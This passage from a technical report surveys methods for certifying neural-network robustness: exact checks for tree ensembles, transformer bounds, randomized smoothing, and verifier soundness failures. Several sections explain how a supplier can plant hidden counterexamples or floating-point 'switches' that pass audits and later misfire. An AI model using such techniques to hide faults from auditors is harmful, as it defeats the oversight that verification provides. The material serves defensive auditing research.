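Their training differed too. The network that scored 74% was trained on 300 million computer-generated images, whereas the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that extra images also raise the certified accuracy of some networks designed for certification, by up to 8 points. To measure how much accuracy is lost by designing a network for certification, a researcher would need to train both kinds of network with the same data and amount of computation, then run attacks and verifiers on each.

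### Exact answers for tree ensembles

The intrusion and fraud detectors in earlier sections were ensembles of decision trees, which need a different method. A tree uses a series of tests to sort each record into an end point, called a leaf, and assigns the same value to every record in that leaf. Each leaf therefore covers a box in the space of inputs, such as "more than 1,500 bytes and a gap of under two seconds". For a single tree, a verifier can list the leaves whose boxes overlap the perturbation set and find the one with the worst value.

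In a tree ensemble, a single input may be unable to reach the worst leaf of every tree. Suppose a detector flags a record when the outputs of two trees add up to more than zero, and an intruder can set the byte count anywhere from 1,200 to 1,600.

| Byte count | Tree A | Tree B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 1,299 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,300 to 1,499 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,500 to 1,600 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

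Bounding each tree separately gives −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, which does not rule out evasion. But no input reaches both minimums, because tree A's requires at least 1,500 bytes and tree B's requires fewer than 1,300. The exact minimum of the sum is 0.5, so the intruder cannot evade this detector by changing the byte count within the allowed range. Like interval bounds, the separate bounds are loose because they ignore that both values depend on the same input.

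An exact verifier searches for the worst set of leaves, one from each tree, whose boxes all overlap within the perturbation set. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, they all share at least one point, so the verifier can check leaves in pairs. But 100 trees with 64 leaves each still have 64^100 combinations, and the general problem is again NP-complete. Mixed-integer encoding also works for trees, with a 0-or-1 variable for each test or leaf.

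The detector that Silva and colleagues attacked is simple enough to check more directly, because only two of its four fields are numeric. CatBoost's usual settings allow at most 254 thresholds per numeric field, which divide the two fields into at most 255 × 255 = 65,025 regions. For a given protocol and connection state, the model gives the same answer throughout each region. If the detector used those settings, an auditor could test one record from every region the allowed changes can reach and obtain the exact robust accuracy, which no better attack could lower.

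### The largest networks verified so far

The network with the most parameters in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in that test, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. Some allowed changes to a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values. The result shows that verifiers can handle a network of this size, but proving 18 selected properties does not establish a certified accuracy. Parameter count is also a poor measure of difficulty, because most units may stay either on or off under a small input change.

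Graphics memory limits how far these methods scale. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to bound a network with one very wide hidden layer, and roughly halved this by splitting the work between two processors. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness to stay practical.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are even harder to certify because their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and linear bounds fit products badly. For example, if q and k can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1, both q − k + 1 and k − q + 1 are valid upper bounds on their product. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, which the second bound matches exactly, but the first bound gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the product is also −1, but the first bound is exact and the second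 gives 3.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) express the smaller of the two bounds with a ReLU, which lets them reuse methods for tightening linear bounds on ReLU networks. This produced tighter results on most of 1,400 tasks with small models that classify text by sentiment. They still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

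The competition results support that description. The competition's two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the designers had removed images on which a standard attack succeeded or that a simple linear method could certify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 cases at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the test contains few known counterexamples that could expose a mistake.

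*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and reports that the predicted next token stayed the same for 40% of samples under very small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some false guarantees, so the paper uses 2, which produced none in 450 checks. These checks are evidence from sampling, which is weaker than the proof a sound verifier would provide.

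Much larger networks can have deterministic certificates if their designers plan for them from the start. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and a known Lipschitz constant. If that constant is K, changing the input by an ℓ2 length of d changes the output by at most K × d, so a margin of m guarantees a radius of at least m/K. For the linear classifier in the first section, K is 5 and the margin is 1, which gives the exact radius of 1/5.

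Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid K, but it is usually so large that the radius is tiny. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so the product stays at 1. Certifying an image then takes little more computation than running the network once. The design excludes standard attention layers, so an auditor cannot use this method to certify an already trained ordinary transformer.

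## Certifying a large model with random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify an already trained model of any size or design, because it needs only the model's predictions. The auditor makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and counts how often the model predicts each class. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees that it would also win the vote for every input within a certain ℓ2 distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved on weaker earlier guarantees by proving one for the largest distance that the vote alone can justify.

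The noise is Gaussian, which means that each input value changes by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Researchers call the original model the base classifier and the majority vote the smoothed classifier. Suppose the base classifier assigns class A to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then outputs A for every input closer than

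radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

### Why the vote implies a radius

When an attacker moves an input, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. To find the limit, Cohen and colleagues work out which base classifier would lose the most votes for A.

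The worst base classifier can assign B to only a share 1 − p of the old cloud. It maximizes B's share of the new cloud by assigning B wherever the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of new density to old rises steadily in the direction of the move, so the worst classifier is linear and assigns B to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

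Its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input, since a share p of the old cloud must fall on the near side. After a move of length d, class A still gets at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

of the votes, where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. This falls to one half when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at d = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the radius is 0.64, and after a move of 0.5 class A still has at least 61% of the votes.

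For the linear classifier in the first section, the formula gives the exact radius. The score at (1, 0.2) is 1, and the weights have length 5, so noise with σ = 0.1 changes the score with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score stays positive unless the noise lowers it by more than two standard deviations, which gives p = 97.7% and a radius of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A smoothed deep network may withstand larger changes than its certificate covers, but nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

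### The certification procedure

The procedure can't run the network on every possible noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to choose the most likely class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often the network predicts it. Using the same copies for both steps would favour a class that came first by chance. From the second count, the procedure calculates a lower confidence bound on p, with at most a 0.001 chance that the bound is too high. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

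Suppose σ is 0.5 and the chosen class gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes. The lower bound on p is about 0.989, and the radius is about 1.15. If the class gets only 50,400 votes, the bound is about 0.499, so the procedure abstains even though the class won a majority.

The largest possible radius comes from a unanimous vote. The bound then follows as it did for a run without failures in the first section:

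p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.81, so the radius is 0.5 × 3.81 ≈ 1.91. More noisy copies raise this ceiling only slowly.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 2.17 |

Stronger noise raises the ceiling in proportion to σ, but it also hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes.

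The permitted error applies to each input separately. If an auditor certifies 1,000 images, on average up to one may get too large a radius because of unlucky noise samples. The auditor can be strict, because reducing the permitted error to one in a million lowers the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 noisy copies only from 1.91 to 1.82.

This error rate does not cover rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a case in which smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. Their corrected procedure runs at almost the same speed and gave very similar certificates for the image classifiers they tested.

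The deployed system has to take a vote over noisy copies of every input, although it can use fewer copies than certification does. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can make abstentions more common by moving the input, within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied. The certificate therefore protects against a wrong class but does not ensure that the system gives an answer.

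### What a radius means in pixels

Most published results for large images include an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly across them alters each one by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013. That is about 0.33 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Stored images normally use whole steps on that scale, so an attacker who edits a stored file must change each altered value by at least one step. Within the same radius, the attacker could change about 16,000 values by one step each, 100 values by nearly 13 steps each, or a single value by 127 steps. Changing every value by one step produces a change of length 1.52, which a certificate at radius 0.5 does not cover.

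### Results on ImageNet

Before smoothing, no certified defence had worked on full-resolution images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. They had to train their network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images usually misclassifies very noisy ones.

Diffusion models, which are behind many image generators, removed the need for this training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used one to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model learns from mixtures of the form

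√a × image + √(1 − a) × noise,

with a between 0 and 1. Multiplying a noisy copy by √a produces such a mixture when σ² = (1 − a)/a. If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's own colour scale, a is 0.8. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in one step.

Image generators normally take many steps, each of which adds fresh noise and can introduce details that were not in the original. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the blurrier images produced in one step. A multi-step method that added no fresh noise did better still in their CIFAR-10 tests, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

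The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for a denoiser followed by a classifier. A poor denoiser lowers certified accuracy but cannot make a certificate false. With the two pretrained models, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

Two papers build on this method. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) search for noise that the denoiser handles badly and train the classifier on the resulting images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) train one network to handle the noise and classify the image in a single pass. The table shows certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

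| Source | Test images | Noisy copies per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures, but they tested only 100 images. The 95% confidence interval for their 74% at a radius of 0.5 is about 64% to 82%, so it is unclear whether anyone has improved on the 2022 result at that radius. Progress at large radii is more convincing. At 3.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29%, compared with 13.1% for Carlini and colleagues.

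No single model achieves all the figures in a table row, because researchers usually report the best noise level for each radius. Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% comes from σ = 0.25. With 10,000 copies, that noise level can certify a radius of at most 0.80, so the same model certifies nothing at radius 1.0. Their 29.5% comes from σ = 1.0, and that model certifies only 50.0% at radius 0.5. A robustness claim about a smoothed model therefore has to include σ.

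Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each input. The theorem requires this choice to stay the same throughout the certified region, so they use a second smoothed model to make the choice and certify it. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error rates add. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, better than an earlier method that also adapts the noise. But in the same tests, Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% and 52.4% at those radii. The adaptive method beat that model only at a radius of 2.0, where it certified 17.0% and the fixed-noise model certified none.

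### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying 50,000 images at that speed would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

Lei and colleagues timed several newer methods on a single, faster processor, with 10,000 copies per image. Carlini and colleagues' method took almost four minutes. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes extra votes, took 52 minutes. A smaller version of Lei and colleagues' own network took 6 seconds. It certified 62.6% of images at 0.5, compared with 64.6% for DensePure.

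An auditor who needs to certify only a small radius can also use fewer noisy copies of the input. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) find in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough with little loss. They also extend smoothing to models that answer questions about images.

Much of the work from 2026 tries to avoid sampling altogether. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote from a single pass. In image-classification tests, its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary smoothing, and the computation it saved made up for the initial computation after about 100,000 inputs. But its guarantee assumes that inputs come from the same source as the images used to calibrate the network, which is not true of an input that an attacker has already altered. Ordinary smoothing does not need this assumption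 because it takes fresh samples around each input.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses altered inputs explicitly. It describes a test that decides whether to approve a prediction, with a guarantee that limits how often the test approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. In the paper's ImageNet experiment at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of inputs using 2,000 passes per input. The test approved 56.11% using 51 passes per input, 50 of them to choose the class.

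However, their guarantee holds only on average over inputs. It allows wrongful approvals on up to 5% of all inputs, and these could all fall in one rare class. An auditor should not add approvals made under this guarantee to a count of individually certified inputs.

Other fast methods need similar care. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of noise on a locally linearised version of the model and reports nearly ten times faster certification. The result is an estimate of the radius, not a certificate, unless the calculation also bounds the linearisation error. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) works with a pretrained network's internal representation of the image and reports competitive accuracy on ImageNet at 9 to 12 times the speed of diffusion methods.

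### The vote, the original model and probabilistic robustness

A smoothing certificate covers only the vote, so a developer who certifies the vote but deploys the base classifier alone to save computing time has no guarantee. Voting also lowers accuracy on clean images. Carlini and colleagues' classifier scored 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet images without smoothing and 82.8% with smoothing at σ = 0.25.

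Auditors can use the same kind of sampling to estimate probabilistic robustness, which is a different property. A model is probabilistically robust at an input if random changes from a stated distribution cause an error no more often than a stated tolerance, such as 5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as robustness to most perturbations rather than all. The definition allows adversarial examples as long as they are rare.

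A small fault in the linear classifier shows the difference. Suppose the classifier wrongly outputs B inside a disc of radius 0.001, centred 0.01 away from the input (1, 0.2), and otherwise works as before. With σ = 0.1, only about one noisy copy in 20,000 lands in the disc, so 97.7% of copies still get the answer A. This one measurement is relevant to three claims:

- The base classifier is not robust at an ℓ2 limit of 0.01, because an attacker can move the input into the disc.
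- The base classifier is probabilistically robust with a tolerance of 5%, because only 2.3% of random changes cause an error.
- The smoothed classifier outputs A for every change shorter than 0.199, even if the attacker moves the input to the centre of the disc. Most noisy copies of that point land outside the disc, so A still wins the vote.

The sampling alone would not reveal that the first claim is true, since 2.3% of errors could all lie far from the input.

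Probabilistic robustness is a suitable standard for hazards that aren't targeted at a model's weaknesses, such as sensor noise, provided that the test noise resembles the real noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* argues that this weaker goal also avoids much of the accuracy loss caused by training against worst-case changes. But it is the wrong standard for an attacker who can aim for the disc. An audit report that includes the claim "robust to 97.7% of perturbations" should therefore specify that the perturbations are random.

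### Why ℓ∞ is difficult

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 radius. An auditor can convert this into an ℓ∞ guarantee, but the resulting guarantee is weak for large images. Changing each of an input's d values by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so a guarantee at an ℓ∞ limit of ε requires a certified ℓ2 radius of at least ε√d.

For a 224 by 224 colour image and the common limit of 8/255, the required radius is about 12.2. Even if the model gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, σ would have to be about 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white and would hide almost all of the picture.

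Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must grow at least in proportion to ε√d on almost all pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise is already close to optimal in how its certificates scale with d. These results apply to methods that treat the model as a black box. A method that uses a particular network's weights, like the verifiers in the previous section, can do better.

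Dimension may limit ℓ2 certificates too. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, derive an upper limit on the radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. They smooth two smaller versions of each image to reduce the problem. Cohen and colleagues, however, point out that a higher-resolution version of the same picture remains recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger radius.

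On small images, the conversion to ℓ∞ works well for small limits. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 covers an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the test set at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier pretrained on a larger image collection. α,β-CROWN proved slightly more, 66.04%, for CNN-7 at 2/255, but the smoothed model has higher clean accuracy (91.2% compared with 83.54%).

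At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius rises to 1.74. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned model certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, whereas α,β-CROWN verified 35.49% of images for the CNN-7 trained for 8/255. Deterministic verification is the better choice for an ℓ∞ claim of that size about a small network.

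## Verifiers that approved networks with known counterexamples

Deterministic verifiers sometimes report proofs of false properties. A reported proof is much harder to check than a counterexample. If no attack succeeds and no other tool can settle the problem, nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 verification competition, for example, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers. These proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

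Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore created problems with known answers by training networks to contain counterexamples that attacks would miss.

### Planting a counterexample

The benchmark consists of 26 small networks of nine designs. Zhou and colleagues trained each one on 20 random points with random labels instead of real images. Each point has 10, 25 or 75 input values. For ten of these points, they chose a second point within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 or 0.5 to become the counterexample. Each value of the second point differs from the original value by at least 98% of the limit, so the second point lies close to a corner of the perturbation set. With 25 input values, that set has about 34 million corners.

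The training loss has two parts:

loss = planting loss + adversarial loss.

The planting loss trains the network to misclassify the chosen points. For each point, the loss is max(0, 0.01 − lead), where the lead is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. Once the lead reaches 0.01, the loss is zero and training stops increasing the lead. The usual cross-entropy loss would keep increasing it, which would make the counterexample easier for attacks to find. In tests on one network design, an average of 5.8 to 10 of the 10 planted counterexamples stayed hidden with the planting loss, compared with at most 1.2 without it.

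The adversarial loss comes from adversarial training on all 20 points, which removes the errors that attacks can find. The two goals conflict because the network must be wrong at the planted point and right everywhere around it. Correcting the latest error tended to bring back earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues prevented this by training on the 300 most recent attacks on each point. When they used only the latest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden.

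All 260 planted points became real errors. The researchers then searched for errors with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, for a total of up to five million steps per input. These attacks found errors near 54 of the inputs. The researchers discarded those inputs, leaving 206 hidden counterexamples.

The attacks probably missed the planted counterexamples because each lies in a tiny misclassified region. In one network with 25 input values and a perturbation limit of 0.5, the planted points were on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. In a vision transformer with a limit of 0.2, the average was 0.00073. A cube that extends 0.00026 in every direction would fill about one part in 10^82 of the first network's perturbation set, so random starting points have almost no chance of landing in it. Adversarial training also shrinks the gradients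 that could lead an attack there.

### False proofs from shared code

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the benchmark, with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. Three of them approved properties that the planted counterexamples violate. The table converts the published percentages into counts of false proofs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for splitting on the network's units and the second is for splitting the input region.

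| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, limit 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, limit 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9, 6 | 9, 3 | 0 |
| Tanh units, limit 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, limit 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, limit 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10 |

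No verifier approved a false property of the other 21 networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false approvals, but neither supports the vision transformers. On the average-pooling networks, they failed to prove anything about the ordinary points, so their lack of false approvals there is little evidence that they handle such networks correctly.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the software library they use to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and outputs the average at each position. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. On the row 3, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, a window of width three that moves three places at a time gives the averages 1 and 2. If it moves one place at a time, it gives 1, 2, 2 and 2. The library always treated the stride as equal to the kernel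 size, so when the two differed, it calculated bounds for a different network without giving a warning.

Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the error, and both verifiers adopted the correction. The study found a fault in α,β-CROWN even though one of its co-authors helps lead that tool's team. Marabou's errors remain unexplained, though its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

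### When both bounds are wrong

On the second average-pooling network's nine remaining inputs, accuracy under AutoAttack and the certified accuracy reported by α,β-CROWN were both 100%, but the true robust accuracy was zero. The two bounds agreed on the wrong value because the verifier was not sound, so an audit relying on them could have reported the network as fully robust on those inputs.

The attacks failed on all 206 inputs partly because the researchers had discarded every input on which an attack succeeded. They had also trained the networks to resist PGD. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often strong attacks miss errors in ordinary networks, but it does show that a network's supplier can hide errors in it that a standard evaluation will not find. The supplier could exploit these errors later without searching for them, having chosen where to put them.

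The benchmark can also miss smaller faults in a verifier. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the ranges in their calculations. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when the ranges were between 26% and 50% too narrow. In another test, the modified tools ignored a random share of the cases in each round of branch and bound, and no false proof appeared until that share reached at least 38%.

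### Proofs about real numbers

Even a verifier without such bugs can be wrong about the program that runs. Most verifiers analyse a network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. The exact answer is 1, but a computer using single precision, a common format for neural networks, gets 0 because it cannot store 2^24 + 1 exactly. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets the right answer. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

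These differences can change the predicted class when the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases using MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer encoding. They took images that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each one until it could only just be certified. They then used the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set with the smallest margin, and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the colour values there until rounding made the network choose another class. Each success was a counterexample to a property that the verifier had reported as proved.

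The searches covered 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five implementations of the same network calculations, for 320 cases in total. They found counterexamples in 82 cases, 16 for digits and 66 for CIFAR-10. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. Many of the other searches failed because the verifier ran out of time before finding a small enough margin.

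Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, so their success rate does not apply to ordinary certificates. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection, since it certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. This protection disappeared when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input. CROWN certified that network, but they found counterexamples on all five implementations.

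Jia and Rinard argue that an auditor can't reliably allow for rounding by verifying a network at a limit of 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because the effect of rounding depends on the network and a malicious designer can magnify it. A verifier can instead include rounding errors in its bounds, but these bounds hold only for the implementation it models. Another option is to restrict weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes any small numerical error.

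Szász and colleagues show that a malicious designer can hide a switch in a network using a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic always gets 1 and approves the network, but on a machine that rounds the sum to 0, the network gives wrong answers on most inputs. Every verifier they tested failed to detect such switches. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the deployed program still rounds. The attacker must tamper with the network and know a good deal about the machine that will run it, so the attack matters most when an auditor examines a model from an untrusted supplier.

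### How the competition counts errors

The annual verification competition must score tools without knowing most of the correct answers. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one in both 2025 and 2026. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to provide a valid counterexample.

In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. This meant that one tool could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it, using a point just outside the perturbation set. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the set. The organisers run it through a fixed version of a reference program, and the outcome depends on the output:

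- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted it gets full points, but the result does not count against other tools.

The reference program also rounds its calculations, so the organisers acknowledge that the outcome of very close cases can still depend on numerical details.

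Eight of the 13 tools had incorrect or unsupported results in the main part of the competition:

| Tool | Problems settled | Incorrect or unsupported results |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The last column counts both wrong answers and missing counterexamples, so it does not give the number of false proofs. Agate is an early implementation, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made it output invalid counterexamples. The organisers credited it with 254 proofs and no counterexamples, so most of its 955 errors are probably violations it reported without valid counterexamples.

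The column can also omit false proofs, because a false proof counts as an error only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reports a property as proved when its search of sampled points finds no violation, a method that its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". It received credit for 204 such results and had only two recorded errors. Apart from those errors, its answers may all be correct, but sampling does not prove them.

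The same gap affects ACT's perfect score on the vision transformers. Marabou also had a perfect score on such networks in 2023, which is a reason to wait for confirmation. The 2026 competition also included 60 problems modelled on SoundnessBench, some with planted counterexamples. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers to judge results directly, which would expose false proofs even when no tool finds the counterexample.

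Vibecheck, the AI-written verifier that came second, is not in the list of errors, and neither are PyRAT, NNV, N2v and Bright. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, with 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, so it did not avoid errors by answering rarely. This is good evidence that a verifier written largely by AI can be as reliable as the best hand-written ones on problems of this kind, although any of these tools could have produced a false proof that went undetected.

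### Proofs that another program can check

One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. For the branch-and-bound example in the section on deterministic verifiers, the proof would list the two cases and the slope of 0.5 that bounds the margin in the second. The checker has to confirm that this slope gives a valid bound, repeat the arithmetic and check that the cases cover every allowed input. These checks do not depend on how the verifier found the slope.

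*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are complex programs built for speed, whereas a proof checker can be simple enough for people to prove it correct. Marabou can produce proofs, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a separate checker in a language that also let them prove it sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as the first certified proof checker for neural networks.

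So far this approach has worked mainly for small networks. According to *PICID* (2025), the only formally verified checker known at the time did not support basic optimisations that verifiers use. *PICID* instead produces proofs in a standard format that existing checkers for logic solvers can read. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that few verifiers produce proofs and that these proofs tend to be extremely large, because a hard problem can require many cases. Existing proof-producing tools do not support abstraction, which speeds up verification by replacing the network with a simpler one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts, one for the simpler network and one showing that any guarantee for it also holds for the original. The competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

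A proof checker must also interpret the network correctly. If it made the same wrong assumption about average pooling as auto_LiRPA, it would accept the same false proofs. Even a correctly checked proof about exact arithmetic does not cover rounding in the deployed program.

### Certifiers with verified code

Another remedy is to prove the certifying program correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, began by looking for faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. That program calculates a network's Lipschitz constant and uses it to certify an ℓ2 radius.

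Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last layer. These changes cancel out, leaving the network's answers and its true Lipschitz constant essentially the same. But a bug made the certifier greatly underestimate the constant when weights were tiny. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,682 were certified but had adversarial examples within that radius, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

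A second bug made the program certify, at any radius, any input whose class scores were all equal. Such an input lies on a boundary between classes, so it has no robustness. A third bug was a rounding error that made the program compute a Lipschitz constant of zero when the weights were very small.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks code against a mathematical specification. The replacement calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof that it certifies only robust outputs. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks and ℓ2 distance, and its developers acknowledge remaining floating-point issues. They also estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, from 2025, describes verifying a mature neural-network verifier directly as close to infeasible.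 AI agents that can write a competitive verifier in two months may reduce that effort.

### Agreement between tools

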